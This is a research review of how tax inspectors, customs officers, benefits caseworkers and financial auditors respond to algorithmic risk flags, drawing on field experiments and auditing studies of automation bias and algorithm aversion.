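Reviewing filings involves two separate tasks. The model is far better than a reviewer at choosing which 500 of 10,000 filings deserve attention, because she has no time to read them all. If she ignores its selection and follows her hunches, she is probably under-relying on it. The second task is deciding whether a flagged filing really contains a problem. A competent reviewer who judges nine in ten correctly is far better at this than the flag, which is right 28% of the time. The experiments suggest that combining her judgment with the flag would improve results on this task, as long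 as she still reads the filing. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but could easily be due to chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a much larger update in *AutoAnalysis* in October, using AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35, so better technology has not removed the shortfall. The update covers only generative AI and excludes simple classifiers and rule-based aids. Many screening models are of these simpler kinds, so the 2024 figures remain the closer guide for most flags.

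The 2026 update does differ on two details, explanations and division of labour, neither of which made a significant difference in 2024. In the update, both were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, and dividing the labour was also associated with better results relative to the stronger partner. The gain from explanations may only mean that people followed a stronger partner more often. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that these comparisons are exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

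Generative models may create a distinct problem because they can present weak inferences in fluent, confident prose. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which doctors followed a large language model's mistaken diagnostic advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such models make automation bias more likely than older aids did, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly. If an agency has a language model write the reason for each flag, a well-written reason could lead reviewers to uphold more false flags. It could also persuade reviewers who have stopped believing in flags to open the file.

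## How tax, customs and securities officials respond to flagged cases

People in a laboratory experiment usually have to respond to every case, but an official with a list of flagged taxpayers can leave a case unopened, drop it halfway, or find the problem and collect little of the money owed. Field studies of tax and customs officials record these outcomes. In most of these studies, flags achieved less than their designers had hoped, but the officials were not always wrong to leave a case unpursued.

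### Inspectors' choices and a risk score in Senegal

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal decided for themselves which firms to audit. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding small or recently audited firms, but no formula. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which inspectors chose half of the annual tax audit programme and a risk score determined the other half.

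The score was a transparent formula, not machine learning. According to an earlier version of the study, Bachas and colleagues' *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (2022), it combined two kinds of indicator. Discrepancies compare a firm's tax return with other parties' reports about it, such as customs records or payments from the state. Anomalies compare the firm's figures with those of other firms. The researchers then ranked firms within comparable groups. The tax administration wanted inspectors to be able to understand the result and explain it to taxpayers, and it had few records of past tax audits to train a model on.

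The programme included two kinds of tax audit. In a full audit, a team of inspectors visits the firm and can request information for up to 12 months. In a desk audit, one inspector works from the office, checking the firm's returns and other data. Each tax unit chose half of its full audits, and the score selected the rest. Each inspector chose 45% of their desk audits, the score selected another 45%, and the last 10% were assigned at random. The selected firms accounted for 24% of corporate tax revenue in the participating tax centres.

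In the latest version, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out cases chosen by the algorithm than cases they had chosen themselves. The algorithm's cases also uncovered 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

These figures differ a good deal from those in Bachas and colleagues' first working paper (2021). The results in the abstract of an April 2024 talk by Brockmeyer differ from both.

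| Version | How often officials carried out the algorithm's cases | Evasion the cases uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Started less often, and finished less often once started | Similar rate, smaller amounts |
| January 2022 | Started 4 points less often | Similar rate, but 5 points less likely to find any |
| April 2024 | Less often | Similar amount, but less likely to find any |
| September 2025 | 18 points less often | 89% less |
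| Latest | 17 points less often | 47% less |

The figures of 18 points and 89% come from the abstract that Bachas and colleagues first issued with the World Bank paper. The World Bank later replaced it under the same paper number, without giving a reason in the new abstract. A possible reason is that the 89% was calculated from the wrong base. If inspectors' cases uncover 189 francs of evasion for every 100 from the algorithm's cases, the inspectors find 89% more and the algorithm finds 47% less, so the two percentages may describe the same gap.

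The newer figures are the ones to use. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) repeat them in their *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. World Bank staff also reran the code on the confidential data, and Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) report in their review of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that they reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. The reproduction confirms the calculations but does not test the study's design.

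Part of the rise from 4 points to 18 may come from a change in what the figure covers. *Intelligent taxation and AI*, an overview by the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation at the London School of Economics, applies the 18 points to full audits, while the 4 points seem to cover both kinds of audit. The change from a similar amount of evasion in 2024 to a large shortfall in 2025 is harder to explain, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact size of the gap.

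### Whether the inspectors were right

If the aim was revenue, inspectors seem to have been right to prefer their own cases, so skipping the algorithm's cases was not necessarily under-reliance. But the firms they chose were also much larger. In the 2022 version, these firms reported 50% to 80% more revenue than the algorithm's firms, and both groups evaded tax at similar rates. At equal rates of evasion, the difference in size alone would mean that the algorithm's cases uncovered 33% to 44% less money. Most of the 47% shortfall could therefore arise because the score does not account for size. An agency could correct this by adding expected revenue to the formula, though it might not want to if it aimed to treat large and small evaders alike.

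How much evasion a tax audit uncovers also depends on how hard the inspector looks. Bachas and colleagues (2021) thought inspectors probably put less effort into the algorithm's cases, although their superiors pressed them to treat all cases equally. Inspectors receive a share of the fines, hold office for life and have considerable autonomy. An inspector who expects little from a case may check it briefly, find nothing and conclude that the score was wrong. The experiment randomised neither the inspectors' effort nor the firms' size, so the shortfall can't be attributed to the score alone.

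Choosing firms by the score was more likely to uncover evasion than the inspectors' own choices among firms with customs or treasury data, but less likely among firms without it. Only about 28% of taxpayers had any third-party data. Using the score for those taxpayers and inspectors' own knowledge for the rest would probably have worked better than either method alone.

Bachas and colleagues estimated that a more sophisticated model, based on machine learning, would have increased the evasion detected only moderately. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, according to the *README* (2025) for their replication files. The estimate has the problem of selective labels. Bachas and colleagues attribute their results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

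### Property values in Dakar

In another experiment with the same tax administration, an algorithm did much better than officials. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied a property tax census in Dakar that required an estimate of the annual rent each property could fetch. The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one group, officials estimated the rents using their own judgement. In the other, an algorithm estimated them from satellite images and features that officials had recorded on site. For the second group, the researchers also calculated values from a pure rule, which used only each property's location and built area, with no input from officials.

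Certified assessors valued 2,289 properties as a benchmark. The average gap from their values was 45% smaller under the hybrid method than under officials' judgement, and 56% smaller under the pure rule. The officials' errors also favoured the rich. Under their valuations, owners of the cheapest fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 3.8% and owners of the most expensive fifth faced 1.7%, although the law implied 4.4% and 8.6%. The hybrid method raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2%, and the pure rule raised it to 6.6%.

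Knebelmann and colleagues attributed officials' undervaluation of expensive houses to limited knowledge rather than collusion with the owners. When officials valued properties from photographs, with nothing to gain from a low figure, they undervalued the expensive ones just as they did in the field. The officials were also biased, since they valued a property 31% lower when told its owner was retired.

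The hybrid did worse than the pure rule because officials entered some of the features wrongly. This shows a risk of letting people supply a model's inputs, but it isn't evidence that reviewers override good advice, because these officials never saw a prediction they could accept or reject. However, they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, and Knebelmann and colleagues suggest letting officials value the bottom fifth of properties if the government's priority is to avoid overcharging those owners.

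The two Senegalese studies differ in ways that help explain their opposite results. The property algorithm learned from 4,916 valuations by assessors, whereas nobody knew how much tax the firms ranked by the risk score had actually evaded. Assessors also supplied the benchmark, which could favour the property algorithm, but it still beat the officials when the researchers trained it on values from their own surveys. Knebelmann and colleagues add that the tax audit inspectors were highly skilled. Following an algorithm helps when it has learned from known answers and the official knows little about the case, and neither was true of the tax audits.

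### Giving officials reasons

Inspectors may also ignore a flag because they can't see from it where to start. Bachas (2018), in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, had identified linking a taxpayer's data across sources as a common difficulty for tax administrations in sub-Saharan Africa. The tax audit experiment in Senegal therefore tested giving inspectors reasons. For a random subset of the desk audits, which included cases selected by inspectors, by the score and by the random draw, the inspector received a list of the most significant risks the score had detected and detailed third-party data about the firm.

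In the 2022 version, the information made inspectors more likely to start a desk audit but did not significantly increase the amount they recovered. In the 2021 version, it made them more likely to finish the case, again without a significant increase in recoveries. Neither version gives clear evidence that inspectors became better at finding evasion, but an agency that judged explanations by the share of flags its staff acted on would have considered the trial a success.

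The trial cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the data, because inspectors received both together. The package may just have saved them time. The trial could also have missed a modest improvement in recoveries.

Importers in Madagascar often understate the value of their goods to reduce the tax. For some high-risk declarations, GasyNet, a public-private partnership that assists the customs service, sends inspectors a report setting out what each item should have cost. The report is not a machine learning flag, but the inspector faces a similar choice about whether to act on an outside judgement.

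*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) uses instrumental variables to estimate the effect of the advice, because GasyNet gave it to the declarations that looked worst, which would bias a simple comparison of declarations with and without it. The method relies on something that affects which declarations get advice but has no other effect on the outcome. The researchers used the share of declarations at the same port and with the same risk score that received advice. Where this share was higher, a declaration was more likely to get advice for reasons unrelated to its own contents. The method would fail if a higher share also changed how inspectors worked, for example by overloading them, but the results held when the researchers accounted for workload.

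The advice raised the share of declarations that inspectors reported as fraudulent by 21.7 percentage points, but raised tax collection by only 5.2 points. Importers' declared values were on average 37% below the values in the advice. Fully correcting a $63 declaration for goods worth $100 raises the taxable value by 59%, so the inspectors recovered only a small part of what the advice implied. Chalendard and colleagues judged the advice accurate enough that, for revenue, inspectors should have applied its prices in full, so by that standard the inspectors under-relied on it.

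The pattern of under-reliance suggests corruption, though the researchers did not observe any bribes. Chalendard and colleagues called a declaration high-stakes if the tax due on it, at the advised value, was more than $10,000, close to an inspector's annual salary of about $11,000. Inspectors were less likely to report fraud on these declarations than on smaller ones with similar undervaluation. They also made smaller adjustments and cleared the goods faster. An inspector who honestly doubted GasyNet's prices would have no obvious reason to doubt them more when more money was at stake, and his bonus, a share of the fines he issued, should have made him keener to pursue these cases. Other possible explanations are that large importers had better paperwork or powerful friends.

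### Risk comments and monitoring in Madagascar

Chalendard and colleagues then ran a randomised trial from October 2018 to February 2019. The customs service's own risk unit wrote detailed comments on the declared values in some randomly chosen high-risk declarations. The unit tagged another random group of declarations to tell inspectors that someone would check their work afterwards.

Among declarations without valuation advice from GasyNet, detailed comments raised reports of fraud by 3.1 percentage points and tax collection by 1 point. They made no significant difference where GasyNet had already given advice, but there were few such declarations. Only comments with specific figures, such as prices or references to earlier transactions, improved the results. The researchers did not randomise how specific a comment was, and the risk unit may have been able to give specifics mainly in the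 more obvious cases.

Inspectors scanned more shipments because of the monitoring tags, but they did not find more fraud or collect more tax. Supervisors can easily see scanning, so an agency that measured diligence by counting scans would have thought the tags were working. Inspectors may have had little to fear from the checks. The trial took place during a presidential election, when they could expect a change of leadership, and in an earlier survey only 6% of inspectors said the service punished unethical behaviour appropriately.

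A detailed comment informs the inspector, but it also leaves a record that someone could later use against him. If inspectors were responding mainly to the threat of being checked, the tags should have raised fraud reports too. They did not, which suggests that the information itself helped. This evidence is not conclusive, because a written price makes misconduct much easier to prove than a tag does.

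The contrast with Senegal may come from what the officials could do with the information. A customs inspector can compare a stated price with the declaration at once, but a discrepancy in a tax return is often only the start of an inquiry. An inspector who knows where to look may still not find enough evidence to support a demand for tax.

### Accurate flags that changed little

Acting on accurate flags can also fail to improve enforcement. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a machine learning model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state to find bogus firms, which are nonexistent firms used to evade tax. Officials inspected firms the model flagged, except for a random group that the researchers withheld. The inspections confirmed that the model was good at identifying nonexistent firms, but they did not significantly increase the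 number of fraudulent registrations the tax department cancelled or the amount of tax it recovered. *Using Machine Learning to Catch Bogus Firms* (Mahajan, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reports the same study, so the two papers should be counted as one.

From studying how the department operated, the researchers identified two reasons for the failure. One is selection bias. IGC's overview gives a partly similar explanation, saying that such models learn from proxies that do not fully match the violations an authority can legally act on. An inspector might, for instance, find an empty office where a firm should be and still lack the evidence to cancel its registration. The other reason is the institutional difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing systems. According to IGC, workflow problems and a shortage of resources limited how far the teams could follow up.

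This result can occur even if no one ignored a flag. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 bogus firms, and the department would have cancelled 60 of them anyway. If inspections raise the number to 64, the model has contributed only four cancellations despite being perfectly accurate. The withheld group allowed Barwahwala and colleagues to measure the model's contribution separately from its accuracy. Their estimates do not rule out a small benefit, but they show that a high rate of confirmed flags is poor evidence that a screening system is having any effect.

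Forecasts of what a model could achieve often leave out whether officials will act on the cases it flags. IGC cites Italian research in which replacing the least productive 10% of tax audits with an algorithm's choices raised detected evasion by 38%. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that several studies of algorithms in taxation analyse completed audits instead of introducing the algorithm and observing the results. Such studies cannot show whether officials would carry out the algorithm's cases as willingly as the old ones, and in Senegal they did not.

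Customs inspections in Paraguay may provide a better test. IGC reports that officers find fraud in 18% of inspected shipments under the existing method and 73% with an algorithm, while the number of full inspections falls by about 70%. At those rates, 1,000 inspections under the old method would find 180 frauds, and 300 under the new one would find 219. *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning*, IGC's page on the project, describes a randomised trial of the algorithm's impact. The project ran until September 2026. If the trial recorded which recommendations officers followed, researchers could separate the quality of the flags from the officers' response to them.

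### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The best-known case of officials giving too much weight to suspicion is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authorities, who also administer childcare benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. A model was only one of the causes, though the scandal is often cited as an example of automation bias.

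Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authorities adopted in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The model used nationality as one of its inputs and gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch. The officials who handled the selected applications could not see what information lay behind a score, so they could not tell whether it came from a mismatch in the figures or from the applicant's nationality.

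Without a reason for the flag, the score was almost impossible to weigh. A reviewer who knows that a late payment triggered the flag can check the payment, and she knows not to count it again as further evidence. If she does not know the reason, she can examine the file from scratch, but she cannot tell whether she has checked what triggered the flag. If she finds nothing wrong, she may fear that the score reflects something she missed.

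Other harm would have occurred even if officials had weighed the score carefully. The authorities suspended people's benefits once the model selected them, so a false flag cost a family money before anyone had investigated it. Under the harsh rules at the time, a missing signature or a late contribution could oblige parents to repay large sums immediately, even if an official found the problem without the model's help. The authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation, which gave them a reason to uphold doubtful accusations.

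The model thus unfairly affected whom officials investigated, while law and policy largely determined what happened to those people. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Its report draws on government documents, parliamentary debates and the findings of oversight bodies, which can establish how the system worked. However, the report does not estimate how many officials would have decided differently without the score, so the case provides no rate of over-reliance to compare with those from experiments.

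In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe describe how the tax administration by default ticked a box labelled "1x1" when someone had unknowingly submitted a faulty return, before anyone assessed the case by hand. The tick meant that the case needed further assessment, but caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had received wrong information and believed it meant verified fraud. As a result, people with the tick lost their right to a personal payment plan.

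These caseworkers gave the marker far more weight than it deserved, but probably not because they were lazy or in awe of a computer. A diligent person given the wrong definition would make the same mistake. Enbergs and colleagues do not attribute the marker to a machine learning model, but the error is still a serious risk for any agency whose flags pass from one office to another.

The tax administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years, during which risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to caseworkers. Until 2019, the administration also trained and tested the models on data from the list, so the flags reinforced the suspicions they were based on.

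Several divisions entered signals in a central database under different standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had recorded a signal, changed it or acted on it. Three entries about the same person might look like three independent grounds for suspicion even if two only repeated the first.

### Why officials leave flags alone

Officials may decline to pursue a flag because they have better information than the model, lack time, stand to gain from inaction, or dislike taking advice from a machine. A record that they did not pursue it does not show which reason applied, but an agency can look for evidence of each.

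If officials drop flags because of their expertise, the dropped cases should contain fewer problems than the ones they pursue. In the Senegalese study, inspectors uncovered less evasion in the cases the algorithm chose than in those they chose themselves, but the study does not show how much evasion there was in the cases they never opened. Counting the unopened cases would not settle the question, because an official who dropped flags at random could drop as many as an expert who dropped the weakest ones. Auditing a random sample of the dropped cases, preferably with inspectors who do not know how each case reached them, would help show whether officials drop the weaker flags.

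Workload should affect officials' own cases as well as the flagged ones, and matter most for long jobs. In the 2022 version of the Senegalese study, inspectors were more reluctant to carry out the algorithm's cases when these were full audits rather than desk audits. A shortage of time could explain this, because an inspector who can't finish everything may reasonably drop the firm he knows least about. Expertise could also explain it, since a bad choice wastes more time in a full audit.

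Corruption is likely to depend on what the official can gain, as it seemed to in Madagascar. In Senegal, Bachas and colleagues found that having the algorithm select cases did not reduce corruption. This weakens one argument for taking the choice away from inspectors, but it does not show whether bribes were part of the reason inspectors left some cases alone.

Algorithm aversion is the hardest explanation to establish because the Senegalese experiment compared cases selected by the score with cases the inspectors chose themselves, not with cases chosen by another person. Inspectors might have been just as slow to start on a list from a colleague in another office, especially if they had already gathered information about the firms they picked themselves. The randomly selected desk audits offer a partial check, since inspectors didn't choose those either. If they neglected the random cases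 as much as the score's, they were probably averse to cases chosen for them in general. Survey experiments on civil servants can change the label on an invented case, but they cannot reproduce the months of work or the money at stake in a real one.

These explanations are compatible. An inspector may drop one flag because she knows the firm, another because the year is ending and a third because the owner is a friend. The figure of 17 percentage points is an average over all such decisions, so the evidence does not support reading it as a measure of aversion or as proof of good judgement.

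### Securities and bank supervisors

All of this evidence comes from tax, customs and benefits authorities, and none of the studies measured how staff at a securities regulator or bank supervisor respond to a flag. The public accounts of the SEC's adviser model and of AI at other American financial regulators describe what staff are supposed to do with a model's output. They do not report what share of flags staff upheld, how many of the upheld flags were correct, or what staff would have decided without the flags. These accounts therefore do not show whether financial supervisors rely on flags too much or too little.

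The tax and customs results suggest what to look for in bank and securities supervision, but they are no substitute for measurements there. A bank supervisor may deal with the same institution for years, so she may have information that the model lacks, as the Senegalese inspectors seemed to. Familiarity could also make her slow to suspect the bank. A securities examiner can often check an adviser's figures against a custodian's records, and in Senegal the score performed better for firms with that kind of outside data. An official who receives no share of a fine has less financial reason to pursue a flag than a Malagasy customs inspector, who does receive one.

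The Indian result is probably the most relevant to a regulator that passes flags from analysts to examiners and then to enforcement lawyers. Even if each group responds sensibly to the cases it receives, the agency may bring no more successful actions than before. To find out whether this is happening, a supervisor would have to follow flagged cases to their final outcome and compare them with similar cases whose flags it had masked or withheld.

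## How financial auditors respond to flagged items

In a financial audit, an accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of serious misstatement. The firm's staff sometimes use software to check every sale or journal entry, then decide which flagged items to pursue. They have too little time to pursue them all, as do the Senegalese tax inspectors, but unlike the inspectors, they work for a firm paid by the company it examines and earn no share of a fine when they find something.

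Most of the evidence on how financial auditors respond to flags comes from experiments in which practising auditors work through an invented case. These experiments can isolate the effect of a flag better than the tax studies could, but their participants don't face the pressure of real clients and budgets.

### Who should defer to an aid

In 1998 Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which tries to explain when professionals rely on a decision aid and how that reliance affects them. The theory addressed why leading professional firms had abandoned intelligent systems that could have saved them labour. According to the summary in *AI Use in Auditing* (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025), the theory predicts that people rely less on an aid the more expertise they have in the task. They rely on it more when the task is complex, when they know the aid well, and when it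 works through a problem much as they would. The theory also predicts that this reliance then erodes their skill. In 2023 Sutton and colleagues extended the theory to include the aid's design, including how transparent it is and how much it restricts the user.

The theory predicts that trainees will tend to follow the software's flags and experienced managers will tend to overrule them. The older studies that Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite mostly fit this prediction. Novices who had to explore for themselves found more weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who relied on a system. In tax compliance work, a system's prompts led novices to make harmful decisions, while experienced users considered the prompts without overreacting. Novice auditors who used a restrictive system thought it had made them better auditors, because the work had become easy. Auditors who believe this have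 little reason to notice how much they depend on the system.

It is debatable whether findings about older aids apply to machine learning. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on the first experiment described below, sets aside earlier research on aids such as checklists for assessing fraud risk. It argues that an AI system simulates human judgement to produce evidence that auditors are supposed to take into account, whereas a checklist only guides their work. A flag falls between the two because it directs attention, as a checklist does, but also implies that something is wrong. The older findings about what people overlook when using a checklist may therefore apply to flags better than the findings about how much weight people give the checklist.

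Seethamraju and Hecimovic also interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners, about AI tools at their firms. The firms generally made the tools optional, though managers who did not use one had to explain why. Interviewees thought that narrow tools, optional use and training would keep auditors in charge of decisions. Seethamraju and Hecimovic were less sure, and warned that early-career auditors in particular might overestimate their own competence. Interviews are a poor way to find out whether auditors defer too much to a tool, since people who do so seldom know it.

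### The same evidence from a person and from a machine

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave financial auditors the same evidence, labelled as coming from either a machine or a colleague. The Senegalese tax study did not compare cases chosen by a machine with cases chosen by a colleague.

The working paper describes an experiment with 170 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms, who had about four years' experience on average. Each took charge of auditing an invented bank, which had set aside an allowance for loans that borrowers might not repay. The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the allowance was $28 million too small, which would mean the bank had overstated its profit. The bank's managers were confident in their figure and preferred not to change it. Each auditor then recommended an adjustment.

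Half the auditors read that the contrary evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and half that it came from the firm's AI system. The researchers described the accuracy and reliability of both sources in identical words. They also varied how the bank had updated the value of the property behind its loans. The bank either applied market data uniformly or relied on the judgement of its loan officers and analysts, and the potential for bias was the same in both versions.

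| Bank's method | Average adjustment, human specialist | Average adjustment, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| More structured | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |
| Less structured | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |

When the bank's method looked rigorous, auditors proposed adjustments that were 43% smaller if they thought the evidence came from a machine. This is a large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. When the method was loose, the gap was about $2 million and could easily be due to chance.

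The adjustment can be read as a rough weight of advice, with the bank's figure as the starting point. For the structured estimate, auditors gave the human specialists a weight of 0.71 and the AI system 0.40. This is good evidence of algorithm aversion but weaker evidence of under-reliance, because nobody knows the right allowance, so neither weight can be shown to be wrong. Auditors stopped about $8 million short of the full adjustment when the advice came from human specialists, and almost $9 million shorter still when it was labeled as coming from AI.

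Auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when its method was structured, whether specialists or an AI system opposed it. But the higher rating significantly reduced the adjustment only when the AI system was the opposing source. The aversion therefore did not come from thinking better of the bank's evidence when a machine disagreed with it. Auditors seem to have found the AI system's evidence easier to set aside once the client had a respectable case, even though both groups agreed that their firm regarded the source as credible. The average credibility ratings were 5.9 out of 7 for the specialists and 5.6 for the AI system.

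The evidence that aversion depends on the client's method is weaker than the evidence for the aversion itself. The researchers excluded 29 of 199 participants for wrongly answering questions about the set-up, including 18 who missed only the question about the bank's method. With everyone included, the difference between the two rows of the table is no longer statistically significant. There is a case for excluding people who did not notice the bank's method, since they could hardly have reacted to it, but excluding people for how they responded to the materials can also unbalance the groups. The published article makes a slightly different comparison, between relatively objective and relatively subjective inputs used by the bank. It reports smaller adjustments with the AI system, particularly when the inputs were objective.

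Technology dominance theory fits these results only in part. It correctly predicts that people with some expertise will resist the technology, and unfamiliarity could have added to their resistance, since only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit. But the theory also predicts that people will rely on technology more when a task is complex, and few tasks in a financial audit are harder than judging such an estimate. It also doesn't explain why auditors would resist a machine mainly when the client has a good answer.

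### Explanations and professional pride

Auditors may discount a machine's result because they cannot see how the machine reached it, in which case a fuller explanation should help. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested this with 98 audit managers who had nearly seven years' experience on average. In the test case, an insurer had reserved $560 million for claims because it expected people to travel 16% less than before the pandemic and so have fewer car accidents. The audit firm's specialist, either a human or a machine, expected travel to be only 10% lower and estimated that the reserve should be $588 million.

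Managers who received a brief memo outlining the specialist's method proposed an average adjustment of $12.76 million when the specialist was a machine and $19.20 million when it was human. Other managers received the same memo with an added section on the specific factors behind the travel forecast. Their average adjustments were $16.66 million for the machine and $15.74 million for the human, so this group showed no aversion to the machine.

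The gap between machine and human disappeared partly because managers trusted the human specialists less. Averaged over the two sources, the adjustment was about $16 million with either memo, so the added detail did not bring managers closer to their firm's evidence overall. It seems to have made them judge the forecast itself instead of who produced it. Commerford and Holman regard that as an improvement, and it probably is, but a firm that expects explanations to make its staff more sceptical of clients would be disappointed. The statistical evidence is also weak. By the usual two-sided test, a change in the gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the added detail had no effect.

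Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, argue that auditors discount AI-based advice to protect their self-regard, rather than because the AI is opaque. Accounting firms have been urging staff to acquire digital skills, and the experienced auditors in the study tended to rank data analytics and IT among their weakest. AI-based advice may therefore remind them that the profession values skills they lack.

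To test this, the researchers asked auditors to write about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest professional skills. In what appeared to be a separate task, the auditors then judged the discount rate that a client's managers had used to value an asset. (A discount rate converts future income into a value today, and a low rate makes an asset look more valuable.) A valuation specialist always pointed out that the managers' rate was aggressive, and only how much the specialist had relied on AI varied.

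Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted the advice when it relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent, while those who had written about their strongest skills did neither. In a second experiment, reported by Moone (2026) in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group who had written about their commute. The researchers recruited participants through large accounting firms in the Netherlands and had them work on paper, in person, which kept them from being distracted. Neither account gives the size of the effects.

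The comparison with the neutral group matters most for practice because it suggests that ordinary auditors, who haven't just been reminded of their weaknesses, also give such advice less weight than they might. It doesn't establish that they give it too little weight, because the specialist was right about the aggressive discount rate in every version of the case, so greater reliance always counted as an improvement. If some of the advice had been wrong, the same exercise might have led auditors to accept that too. Similarly, in Commerford and colleagues' experiment, the AI's evidence was never plainly mistaken, so deferring to it could not count as an error.

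### Flags from an inherited test

Auditors can also neglect a correct flag even when they don't dislike machines. Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby (2025) studied data analytic tests, the programs and charts that auditors use to find odd patterns in a company's figures. Auditors often design such a test for one client and leave it to their successors when they move to another job. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes the experiment. A test showed that a company's sales mostly agreed with its other data and with industry trends, but one part of the data did not agree, which raised the possibility of fraud.

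The 173 practitioners read one of three versions of this scenario, which differed only in where the test came from:

| Origin of the test | Share who pursued the red flag |
|---|---|
| The auditor had developed it | 54% |
| The auditor had inherited it | 26% |
| The auditor had inherited it, with a memo on its development | 34% |

Auditors counted as pursuing the flag if they said more work was needed and took the matter to a superior or the company's management. The gap between auditors who developed the test and those who inherited it was 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way if the three groups were of equal size. On that assumption, the effect is almost certainly real but could be anything from modest to very large. The researchers attribute it to psychological ownership, the feeling that the test is one's own.

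They also concluded that the memo helps, and it is cheap. But it recovered only 8 of the 28 points on this outcome, and a difference that small between groups of that size could be chance. Two-thirds of the auditors who had the memo still did not pursue a possible fraud.

Auditors usually inherit machine learning flags, because the people who build the model seldom work on the audit in which it raises them. Most auditors who see its output are therefore in the position of the group that pursued 26% of red flags, or at best of the group with a memo. This neglect doesn't involve comparing the model with a human source, so attributing it to algorithm aversion would mistake the cause and probably lead to the wrong remedy.

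Auditors may also ignore a flag because the model is opaque. Seethamraju and Hecimovic point out that a model may list outliers without showing why they stand out or what the auditor should look for. Auditors have to document the basis for their conclusions, which is hard when that basis is a score nobody on the team can explain. An auditor who ignores such a score may just be following the documentation rules.

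### False alarms, budgets and the client

Auditors traditionally test sales by drawing a sample and checking each item. Software can check every sale, but this can give auditors many more flags to follow up. If a company records 100,000 sales and the test wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, the team has about 1,000 false flags to clear. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, also notes in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that a procedure covering a whole population may give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing gives about each item in a sample.

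Frequent false alarms can teach people to dismiss true ones, and whether financial auditors learn to do this depends on what their firm rewards. Suppose a senior auditor spends five hours following up each of ten flags, and 28% of the flags are right, as in the example caseload. About three will reveal a problem, and the other seven will take 35 hours and turn up nothing. A manager who judges her by results will see 35 hours over budget. If she had dismissed all ten, he would have seen an audit that finished on time, and any misstatement might not have been discovered until both of them had moved on.

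A manager can remove the penalty for fruitless inquiries by giving auditors credit for every well-founded follow-up, whatever it finds. This matters most when many flags are wrong. If 80% of flags were right, an auditor judged by results would have only two fruitless inquiries in ten to explain, and little reason to hold back. When only 28% are right, judging her by results discourages the follow-ups that credit would encourage. But credit for every inquiry can also lead her to chase flags that a brief look at the file would have cleared. The manager therefore needs to judge whether the auditor's reasons for opening or closing an inquiry were sound at the time.

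The client adds to the pressure. Pursuing a flag often means asking the company's managers for an explanation, and may end with the auditor demanding that they report a lower profit. Managers want to avoid that, and they usually have an explanation ready. Even a wrong explanation can help a tired auditor, who mainly needs something that will look reasonable in the file. This may be part of why auditors in Commerford and colleagues' experiment gave so much less weight to the AI system's evidence when the estimate was structured. An orderly method based on market data is easy to defend to a superior, even if someone chose the data to get a favorable result.

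The working paper notes, however, that financial auditors have strong legal and regulatory reasons not to dismiss their own firm's contrary evidence. A flag leaves a record, and after a fraud comes out, an inspector or a claimant's lawyer will ask what the auditor did about it. So an auditor who wants to avoid trouble is more likely to investigate a flag just far enough to justify closing it than to ignore it openly.

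A superior's wishes can affect how an auditor uses a tool. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 financial auditors judged whether a client had overvalued one of its business units. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the client's analysis, all of which made the unit look more valuable than it was. They told some auditors that the partner in charge thought past audits had been too sceptical, and others that the partner thought past audits had not been sceptical enough. They also described the analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

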